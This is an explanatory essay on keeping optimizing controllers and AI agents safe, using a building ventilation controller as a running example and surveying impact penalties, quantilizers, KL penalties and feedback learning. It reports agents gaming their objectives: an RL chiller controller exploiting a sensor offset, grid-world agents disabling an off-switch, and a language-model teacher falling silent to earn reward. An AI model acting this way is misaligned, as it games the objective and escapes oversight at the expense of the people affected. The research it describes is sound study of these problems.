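A fixed limit can be wasteful when conditions change. Six people in the meeting room need only 60 L/s of fresh air, and on a cool day 150 L/s provides all the cooling they need. A permanent minimum of 400 L/s makes the fan draw about 19 times as much power as it would at 150 L/s. The building's owner will be tempted to lower the minimum, perhaps forgetting that the room also hosts meetings of 40. An occupancy sensor would let the limit vary, but the limit would then depend on that sensor, and all 104 occupancy sensors in Jung's census gave constant readings.

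A limit can also become too weak. If the clinic turns 20 offices into isolation rooms during an epidemic, the cap on the original isolation room doesn't cover the new ones. Someone has to add 20 more caps and check that each room has enough exhaust.

### Working at the edge all day

Optimizers tend to use whatever slack a limit leaves. In one of the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, the water supplied to the buildings could be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a sensor in a shared pipe. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the shared sensor read 43 °F. The RL controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and bring the shared sensor to exactly 45 °F.

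Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, because the controller had learned to correct for a miscalibrated sensor. They are right if the shared sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was accurate instead, the water was really at 47 °F and would have removed less moisture from the air than the limit was meant to ensure.

The old margin of 2 °F would have absorbed such an error. An optimizer that saves energy by supplying warmer water will use up the margin whenever it can, so a small calibration error can affect the building for hours every day. The barrier filter has the same weakness because it lets carbon dioxide rise toward 500 ppm in every long meeting. Engineers can set the limit tighter than necessary, as Gamble and Gao did with their operating range, but this reduces the savings.

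### Limits that nobody listed

Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable but found it very hard to list every constraint in advance. The managers had never needed to state their knowledge so precisely. The 83 limits came from earlier experience and many discussions with the managers and Trane.

The first list of limits was sometimes too strict. At times the limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. At other times, the researchers noticed that the limits blocked actions taken under Trane's old rules that the new controller would also have chosen. In both cases, they worked with Trane to correct the limits.

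A missing limit is harder to discover this way. It leaves the controller with more options, so it doesn't cause the controller to run out of actions, and no alarm goes off when a quantity that nobody listed becomes dangerous. The old rules may contain years of unwritten knowledge about the building, but they take over only if the new controller breaks a listed limit, the software fails, or a person notices a problem.

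## Can general caution protect what the agent does not represent?

An interlock protects only what someone thought to list, so researchers have looked for kinds of caution that don't need a list. One is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for changing the world, or what it can do in the world, more than the task requires. Another is keeping the agent close to behavior that people already accept.

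### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's present state with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is certain to get there eventually and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version also lowers R when the trip takes many steps.) If s_t is the present state, s′_t the baseline and |S| the number of states, the penalty is the average loss of reachability:

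d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus β times this penalty, where β sets how cautious it is.

Suppose a robot can be on either side of a room and a vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four. Once the vase breaks, the robot can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. With two vases there are eight states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both.

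A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. In a simulated test, agents with the cruder measure pushed a box into a corner and could never get it out. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

The choice of baseline also matters. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it was irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. Agents did neither when the baseline was doing nothing for only the latest step. But Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing, so this baseline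 compares spilling coffee in the car with a crash and gives no penalty for the spill.

### Preserving other abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent maximizes

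R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

If a factory robot can score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals by waiting, and breaking a machine cuts one score to 4, the fraction is 6/20, or 0.3. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent could disable its own off-switch without penalty, because staying on only raises its scores.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds:

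| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

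The version of relative reachability in this table used the older baseline, in which the agent never acts. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with their design choices. Their agent had a perfect model of each grid world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test. With λ above 1, the agent was so cautious that it never finished its task, because finishing ended its ability to do anything else.

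### What an impact penalty can detect

The agent computes both penalties from the states in its own model. If the robot's model leaves out the vase, it has only two states, one for each side of the room. The robot can still reach both after the vase breaks, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. An impact penalty is part of the objective, and no objective can score two actions differently if the model describes their outcomes identically.

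Defenders reply that abilities are correlated. Turner and colleagues argue that damage to one goal usually interferes with many others, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve the one its designers intended. In their experiment, just five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which is good evidence for the correlation. But each random goal assigned a score to every state of the grid world, and those states included the crate, the person and the vase. The experiment shows that nobody has to tell the agent which of the things it represents are important, but it doesn't test whether the agent would protect things missing from the states.

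Correlation can still help when something the agent doesn't represent affects something it does. If broken glass slows the robot's wheels, a robot that has learned where it slows down may avoid the vase without having a variable for vases. Stale air in the meeting room doesn't slow the fan or change the temperature, so the controller has no such correlation to learn.

Without discounting, relative reachability penalizes only irreversible changes, so it might not penalize stale air even if the model predicted carbon dioxide. An airflow of 400 L/s supplies a volume of air equal to the room's 300 m³ every 12.5 minutes, so the controller can always restore the earlier carbon dioxide level. The penalty would therefore allow the controller to leave 40 people in bad air for a whole meeting.

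In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri raise further objections, although they report no experiments. Relative reachability assumes that the agent observes its environment completely. They concede that attainable utility preservation may not need complete observation if the agent can learn the values some other way. Both methods also have to learn their reachability or ability estimates before the penalty works, and until then the agent may cause the side effects it is meant to avoid.

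*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the predicted abilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A score based on a carbon dioxide sensor would make the penalty cover fresh air, but someone would have to think of fresh air before adding that score.

### Sampling from the best of past behavior

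Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent, called a quantilizer, whose guarantee covers harms that nobody has named. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the daily plans that a building's operators have used in the past. It ranks these plans by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

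This works because the probability p(a) that the quantilizer picks plan a is at most D(a)/q for every plan, a property Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* For a plan inside the top fraction, p(a) = D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the probabilities of the kept plans add up to 1. A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is at most D(a)/q, and every other plan gets zero.

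Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

which is 1/q times its expected value under the base. The agent never calculates c, so the bound holds for stale air, mold or anything else, whether or not the model contains it.

Suppose that one of 1,000 past daily plans broke the fresh-air rule and q is 0.1. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans that score best on comfort and energy. The bad plan may well be one of them, since skimping on air saves fan energy, but even then the chance of picking it is 1%. An ordinary optimizer that always took the best-scoring plan might choose the bad one every day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples in which one is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but choosing as selectively as possible might yield only bad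 apples.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer scores best on the stated objective among methods that keep the expected unnamed cost to at most 1/q times the base's in the worst case. If a method picks some plan 50 times as often as the base does, all of the unnamed cost might belong to that plan, and the expected cost would then be 50 times the base's.

The proof requires c to be nonnegative. Suppose half of the past plans did unnoticed harm and the other half did equal unnoticed good, so c averaged zero. If the harmful plans save more energy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only from those. *When to use quantilization* calls it doubtful that anyone can rule out large hidden benefits in fully general tasks, and suggests that plain imitation is safer there.

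### From one plan to many steps

The bound applies to whatever the agent samples as a unit. If a controller quantilizes each of n steps separately, every step can multiply a probability by up to 1/q, so a whole sequence can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it is under the base. For a fault with a base rate of 0.1% and q = 0.1, the bound is 1% after one step, 10% after two and 100% after three, so by the third step it no longer limits the probability of the fault.

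The worst case can happen. Suppose that under past operation, one summer day in ten is humid indoors, independently of the days before, and the humid days use the least energy. Mold grows only after ten humid days in a row. Under past operation, any given ten-day period has a one in 10 billion chance of being humid throughout. A controller that quantilizes each day with q = 0.1 picks a humid day every time, so mold is certain. If it quantilized whole ten-day plans instead, the chance of mold would be at most one in a billion.

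The problem doesn't arise when each day's cost is separate from every other day's. Over 1,000 days, the meeting room's controller would break the fresh-air rule at most ten times on average, compared with once under past operation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this kind of independence to extend quantilizing to decisions over many steps. It treats the unknown cost as a penalty on each step's reward, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

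### What the record leaves out

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. A building's log may not be a trustworthy source, because the operators may have acted on information that the log doesn't contain.

Suppose that in cool weather, when 150 L/s is enough for cooling, the meeting room holds 40 people on half the days and six on the rest. The operators check the calendar and set the airflow to 400 L/s for large meetings and 150 L/s for small ones. They never break the fresh-air rule. The log records only airflow and temperature.

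A controller that draws plans at random from this log will supply 150 L/s to a large meeting on a quarter of all days. If it quantilizes with q = 0.5 to save energy, it will choose 150 L/s every day and break the rule at every large meeting, which is half of all days. This failure rate exactly meets Taylor's bound of 25% / 0.5 = 50%. The operators' own failure rate was zero, but the bound uses the 25% rate that comes from sampling their log without the calendar. The guarantee therefore still depends on what the controller represents, because past actions have to be safe across the circumstances it can't tell apart, not just in those where the operators took them.

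### Events without precedent

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps many possible models of the world and uses past experience to update its confidence in each. It considers the most probable models, taking enough of them to cover a share β of its belief, and picks the policy whose worst-case result across those models is best. A trusted mentor chooses instead when the mentor might do much better or when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

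For any event that has never happened, the true model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence collected before the event can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the twin, and causing the event looks worthless. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

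Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time, except possibly through the mentor's choice, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w),

where w is the true model's initial weight and c_E is the twin's initial weight relative to it. If w is 0.1 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999. The agent still performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and it defers less and less often.

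The agent's set of models must include ones that can detect the event from the record of actions and observations, though nobody has to describe the event. In the meeting room, the controller's record contains airflows and temperatures. A model could not compute from these whether people are short of fresh air, but it could compute whether the airflow is below 400 L/s. If the airflow has never been that low, a sufficiently pessimistic controller will probably leave it alone, and everyone will have enough air. But once the operators have used 150 L/s for six people, low airflow has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules it out in a meeting of 40.

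The calculation is also intractable except with very simple sets of models, so the proof is about an ideal agent and does not give engineers a method they could use.

### Staying near a reference policy

Language model developers already use a looser form of closeness. They train a model to earn reward but penalize its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the same model before this training. If the new policy takes action a with probability π(a) and the reference policy with probability π₀(a), the divergence is Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

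A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any outcome at most ten times as likely as its base does, so its divergence from the base is at most log 10, or about 2.3. A policy that meets this divergence limit can still make an accident far more than ten times as likely, because the divergence is an average. Raising the chance of an accident from one in a million to one in ten adds only about 1.1 to the divergence, whereas the quantilizer could raise that chance to one in 100,000 at most.

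Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this matters when the reward contains heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy can then put a probability of 0.1% on outcomes with errors above 10,000, which the reference policy produces once in 100 million cases. This raises the average reward by about 20 at a divergence of only 0.01. Putting a smaller probability on errors above a million gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.00015. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, putting the same probabilities on errors this large would require a divergence of about 10 in either case.

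In the heavy-tailed case, the reward can grow without limit while the true utility stays no higher than the reference policy's, so the optimization is wasted but not yet disastrous. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including an unmodeled loss. A policy almost identical to the reference can therefore have an enormous expected loss if the worst accidents are bad enough.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which they take as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. They prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty can raise utility without limit, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

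A different distance gives a firmer bound. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the χ² divergence, which is the average of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 under the new policy, where μ and μ₀ are how often the new and reference policies visit each state and action. It reacts much more strongly to rare events. The accident that added 1.1 to the KL divergence adds about 10,000 to this one. Let r be the correlation between the stated reward and the true one under the reference policy. With gains measured in standard deviations, the paper proves that

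true gain ≥ (1/r) × (stated gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the stated reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. But to know r, somebody has to measure how well the stated reward tracks everything people care about, including fresh air.

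### When the reference is itself a guess

These results take the reference policy as given. In practice it is often a learned imitation of people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can undo the protection. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the people would never take. For every model of those people, there is another that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and then predicts whatever actions maximize reward. The imitator has to give this second model some weight, so an agent can take those reward-maximizing actions while staying close to the imitator.

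The divergence this requires depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the objective and the event. If both are simple, the divergence can be small, however much human behavior the imitator has seen. The twin made Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious, but it has the opposite effect here because the imitator averages over its models instead of preparing for the worst one.

Their experiment used the language model Mixtral in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When total divergence was limited to 20 per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student replied with nothing. Falling silent increased the divergence at first, but staying silent added almost nothing more.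 Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the agent's in 88.7% of comparisons. With a limit of 10, the agent was silent less consistently, but GPT-3.5 still preferred the original Mixtral's teaching in 84.7% of comparisons.

The result is bad teaching, not a catastrophe, but the experiment shows that a limit on divergence can permit behavior the imitated people would almost never show. Silence was probably the best way to earn reward in this conversation, though the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple in general.

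Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true model of the people it imitates is among the plausible ones, the agent never takes an action that those people would never take. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I would never do" to "don't do anything I might never do". They could not test the imitator because nobody yet knows how to approximate it well.

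### The price of caution

A quantilizer can only pick plans that its base contains. In an invented example, a building's past daily plans used between 80 and 120 kWh, spread evenly, and a new kind of plan could use only 60. A quantilizer based on the past plans can't go below 80 kWh, whatever the value of q. With q = 0.1 it averages 82 kWh, compared with the operators' average of 100. Lowering q to 0.01 saves only another 1.8 kWh and makes the bound on every hidden cost ten times weaker.

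*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimization on the grounds that it would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, harmful or not. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the task, and many building owners would be happy with the 18% saving.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately poor objectives, such as making a hopping robot lean forward when the designer wanted it to travel. Ordinary RL agents scored well on the stated objective but badly on the real one, and quantilizers trained on human play beat them in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the same players, the quantilizers did clearly better in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. One reason may be that a small q leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380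 recorded pinball games is about four games.

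## Can an agent find out what its model lacks?

Quantilizers and pessimistic agents avoid unnamed harms by staying near past behavior, which limits how well they can perform. Alternatively, people can tell the agent when it does harm. How much it can learn from this feedback depends on what it already represents.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues' paper on environment shaping also describes a method for learning about side effects from feedback. The agent keeps its task model and learns a penalty for side effects, which it treats as a second objective. The task takes priority, but the agent may give up a set amount of task performance, called the slack. Within that limit, it picks the plan with the lowest penalty.

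Once the agent knows which actions cause side effects, it can plan once with those actions and once without them to calculate the smallest slack that avoids every side effect. If the quickest route takes 20 steps and the quickest route around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3. If the rug blocks every route, no slack is enough, and the user has to decide how much delay to accept for a partial improvement.

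Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on simulated 15×15 grids. In one test, a robot pushes a box to a goal, with a penalty of 10 for each push over one kind of surface, 5 for another and nothing elsewhere. In the other, a car pays 2 per move at low speed and 1 at high speed, with a penalty of 5 for driving fast through a puddle, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. They compared several kinds of human feedback:

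| Feedback | What the agent learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Much less harm after 500 queries |
| Strict approval | A yes or no for randomly chosen actions, with a no for any harm | Much less harm after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | The same, but with a no only for severe harm | Mild harm continued |
| Corrections | A person who stops each harmful action and names a better one | Much less harm from few samples |
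| Demonstrations | Differences between a person's actions and its own plan | Better than no feedback, but harm did not always fall to a low level |

Demonstrations worked less well partly because they contain no information about places the demonstrator never went. The agent also treats every difference between a demonstration and its own plan as a sign of harm, although many differences are harmless. Corrections avoid both problems along the agent's own route, but someone has to watch the agent constantly.

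### The surface type was already there

The box-pusher's state records its position, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Nobody had told the robot that rugs matter, but it could already distinguish a rug from bare floor. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) explicitly assume that side effects correlate with features in the agent's state.

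An agent can learn to prevent a harm without perceiving the harm itself. If the meeting-room controller had data on the airflow and the number of people, it could learn from complaints to supply more air to large meetings, even without a variable for carbon dioxide.

Learning suffered when Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the robot's description, as it did in their shaping tests. The same description, "pushing the box", sometimes came with a penalty and sometimes didn't. If rugs cover a fifth of the floor and each push over a rug carries a penalty of 10, the robot learns an average penalty of 2 per push. It then predicts a penalty of 40 for a 20-push route, whether the route crosses the rug or goes around it, so the feedback gives it no reason to go around.

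They also removed the puddles and pedestrians from the car's state, so it could predict harm only from its speed. The car can still avoid splashing anyone by driving slowly everywhere, but that doubles the cost of a trip otherwise made at high speed, and the slack may not allow it.

### Learning where the representation fails

An agent can learn where to distrust its representation instead of repairing it. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car can't distinguish an ambulance from ordinary traffic, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. The researchers call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks the same to the agent. The agent asks for help in such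 states.

A single report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of good reports proves that it is safe. If the action is wrong in 1% of the look-alike cases, 100 random checks will find no error 37% of the time.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues predict blind spots in states nobody has checked by assuming that blind spots correlate with features the agent does represent. For example, emergency vehicles may have unusual sizes or colors. They tested this in two video games, with a simulated judge that objected only to serious mistakes.

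In one game, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit and now had to avoid bad fruit that looked the same to it. Researchers scored its predictions of its own blind spots with F1, which combines the share of blind spots found with the share of predicted blind spots that were real, and equals 1 if both are perfect. On unseen states, F1 was 0.70 when the judge checked randomly chosen states, 0.52 when the judge corrected the agent, and 0.15 when the judge gave demonstrations and then reviewed where the agent would have acted differently. In the demonstrations, the judge moved away from bad fruit early, so the agent got no reports about being close to one.

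In the other game, a bird had to fly low near copper pipes, but the agent couldn't tell copper from steel. An agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored 12.7. An agent that learned its blind spots from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125, closing a little over half the gap. One that learned them from reviewed demonstrations asked 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking.

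### When no known feature explains a correction

A correction can be a clue that the agent's model is missing something. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while people push it toward the path they want. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table. Most methods assume that some set of weights explains each push. Their method also estimates its confidence, β, that the known features can explain the push.

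The estimate compares the actual push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people are assumed to mind effort. Suppose the robot moves in two dimensions, has a feature only for height, and λ is 1. If someone pushes 3 units down and 0.5 sideways, β is 2/(2 × 0.25), or 4. If they push 3 units down and 4 sideways, β is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. Pushing sideways doesn't change the height, so in the second case the person was probably correcting something the robot has no feature for.

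When β is low, the robot leaves its weights almost unchanged. In a study with 12 people, this significantly reduced errors when they corrected the cup's tilt and the robot had no feature for tilt, but the robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright. The method made no significant difference when the robot had the relevant feature.

The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping the coffee away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. With one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. With another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that those people were trying to avoid the laptop. Adding features makes this mistake more likely because each new feature might fit the demonstrations by accident.

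A poor fit between a correction and an agent's known features doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that first checks whether an object has moved. It shifts the correction back to the object's old position and tests whether a known feature explains it there. If one does, the robot adapts that feature to the new position.

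### Teaching a new feature

If a feature really is missing, a person may be able to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away. The feature should get weaker at every step, so each pair of points on the path is a training example. The average path in their experiments had 39 points, which gives 741 pairs. A neural network learns the feature from about ten paths, and the robot then uses the person's original correction to decide how much weight to give it.

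This produced objectives closer to the intended ones than learning from full demonstrations did. Twelve people who taught a simulated arm did much better than chance and not significantly worse than the researchers. But all of them had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who only senses that the robot is doing something wrong may find it harder to produce a useful trace.

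The network's main input is 27 numbers that give the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. A new feature is therefore a new combination of things the robot already measures. The robot could not learn from any trace to treat a full cup differently from an empty one, because the 27 numbers are the same for both.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, add information about each object, such as its type and whether it is open. They also let people correct the robot by moving the objects while the arm repeats the same motion. This helps when a cup stands next to the laptop, because pushing the arm away from one also pushes it away from the other, which leaves unclear which object matters. In that test, no model learned that only the laptop mattered when people pushed the arm, but one did when the researchers moved the laptop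 instead.

Ngui and colleagues also taught the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Two of their models learned almost no penalty for a closed cup, while Bobu and colleagues' older method learned the same penalty for both cups because it has no input that distinguishes them. Ngui and colleagues entered the object information by hand and produced all the corrections themselves, so they have not shown that ordinary users can teach a robot this way.

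A robot can also ask about features that people may have neglected. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop varies, the demonstrator may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the new demonstrations improved the robot's choices by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it named the feature, and worsened them by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

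These effects are small, and the robot in the study always named the right feature. More importantly, the robot chooses from a list of features that someone gives it in advance, so it can find a feature it has neglected but not one missing from the list.

Agents often don't look for facts even when they are available. *ACCORD* (2026) analyzes failures of language-model agents on simulated household tasks and simulated tasks with everyday apps. The agent acted before getting information it needed in 8 of 30 household failures and 11 of 30 app failures. One agent, asked to delete a payment card everywhere, deleted it from a single app and assumed no other app had stored it.

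### Clues in the objective and in the room

People also leave evidence of what they want without correcting anyone. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer's stated objective as evidence about the intended one. Suppose a designer writes an objective for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The objective worked well in places without lava, so it gives no evidence about whether lava is harmless. A robot that plans cautiously under this uncertainty will go around the lava.

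Shah and colleagues, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), infer people's preferences from the state in which the robot finds a room. If people have walked around the room for months and a fragile vase is still standing, they have probably taken care not to break it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the robot can draw this conclusion only if it knows how the environment works. If it doesn't know that vases break when people bump into them, it can't treat an intact vase as evidence of care. They also note that inverse reward design doesn't scale to large, complex settings, as its developers acknowledge.

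Both methods require the agent to detect the thing in question. If lava and dirt give the same sensor readings, the robot has no reason to be uncertain when it reaches the lava.

The meeting-room controller could reason similarly about airflow. Suppose it takes over a room where the operators have supplied 400 L/s for years, although 300 would have cooled it with much less fan energy. They probably had a reason, so the controller could keep the higher airflow without knowing anything about fresh air. But if the operators had neglected fresh air and supplied 300 L/s, the same reasoning would lead the controller to repeat their mistake.

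### Unawareness in decision theory

Decision theorists distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. An uncertain person can list the possibilities but doesn't know which is true, while an unaware person has left a possibility off the list.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that doesn't know all the actions it could take but knows it may be missing some. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions over many steps.) They give the agent an "explore" action, which may reveal a new action. For example, a building controller might discover it can move the outdoor-air damper separately from the fan.

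They prove that the probability of discovery determines whether the agent can learn to act nearly optimally. If the probability is too low, no algorithm can guarantee this. If it is somewhat higher, the agent can succeed but may need exponential time. If it is high enough, polynomial time is sufficient. Their algorithm works even when the agent doesn't know how many actions remain to be found.

Suppose one useful action remains, and let D(t) be the chance of finding it on attempt t after all earlier attempts have failed. The chance of never finding it is the infinite product (1 − D(1))(1 − D(2))(1 − D(3))… If no single attempt is certain to succeed, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of all the D(t) is finite:

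| Chance of success on attempt t | Chance of never finding the action | Attempts needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50% | No number is enough |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0 | 99 |
| Always 1% | 0 | 459 |

In cases between these, the agent can take exponential time to find the action. If the chance that it hasn't found the action after n attempts is 1/(1 + ln n), it will eventually find it, but it needs about 10⁴³ attempts for a 99% chance of success.

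Halpern and colleagues consider unknown states less of a problem than unknown actions, because an agent that reaches a new state can start learning about it. That is true if the agent recognizes the state as new. When the air in the meeting room becomes stale, the controller's temperature and airflow readings stay the same, so it detects no new state to explore.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) ask how beliefs should change when someone thinks of a new possibility. In their "reverse Bayesianism", the person adds the new possibility and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. Ordinary Bayesian updating instead rules out possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

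Suppose someone in the meeting room lowers the temperature setpoint, and an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the person likes cooler rooms and a 40% chance that it was an accident. The engineer then realizes that the air may be stale and gives that explanation a probability of 50%. The other two fall to 30% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new explanation should get. It also assumes that thinking of stale air gives the engineer no reason to revise that ratio.

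### What an override can mean

The same three explanations are possible whenever someone overrides the controller. Suppose 40 people are in the meeting room, and air at 13 °C flows in at 300 L/s to keep it at 21 °C. Someone finds the room stuffy and lowers the setpoint to 19 °C, because the thermostat is the only control they can reach. The incoming air is now 6 °C cooler than the room instead of 8 °C, so removing the same heat takes 400 L/s.

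| How the controller treats the override | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As noise | Restores 21 °C | The room stays stuffy |
| As a preference | Keeps 19 °C | People get enough fresh air but may be cold |
| As evidence of an unknown variable | Keeps the change for now and alerts an engineer | The engineer may discover the lack of fresh air |

When the program in the New York office reversed an override, it effectively treated the override as noise. Treating it as a preference would probably stop the complaints about stuffiness at first. But if the controller later supplies air at 11 °C to save fan energy, it needs only 300 L/s to hold 19 °C, and the room becomes cold as well as stuffy. The controller has made the same mistake as the robot that inferred that people cared about the laptop.

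A pattern in the overrides could help distinguish the explanations. Suppose people override the controller in 12 of 20 large meetings and 1 of 80 small ones, all at 21 °C and 300 L/s. A controller with the meeting calendar could detect that overrides are much more common in large meetings, which neither accidents nor a general taste for cooler rooms would explain well. Without the calendar, its data would show only 13 overrides in 100 meetings with identical readings, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

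Ramakrishnan and colleagues' reasoning suggests that an engineer shouldn't dismiss the 13 overrides just because the 87 quiet meetings outnumber them. Real people are less reliable than the simulated judge in that work and may change a setpoint by mistake. But repeated overrides under identical readings are a good reason for an engineer to visit the room with a portable carbon dioxide meter.

### Harms that nobody reports

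Ramakrishnan and colleagues and Saisubramanian and colleagues both studied corrections in which the agent treats an action as acceptable if nobody interrupts it. This makes sense when the person watching can see all the harm, but people may not notice stale air, or may blame their tiredness on the meeting. A controller that learned this way would record 1,000 hours of stale air without an override as 1,000 hours of approval, and would end up more confident that low airflow is safe than it was before any feedback.

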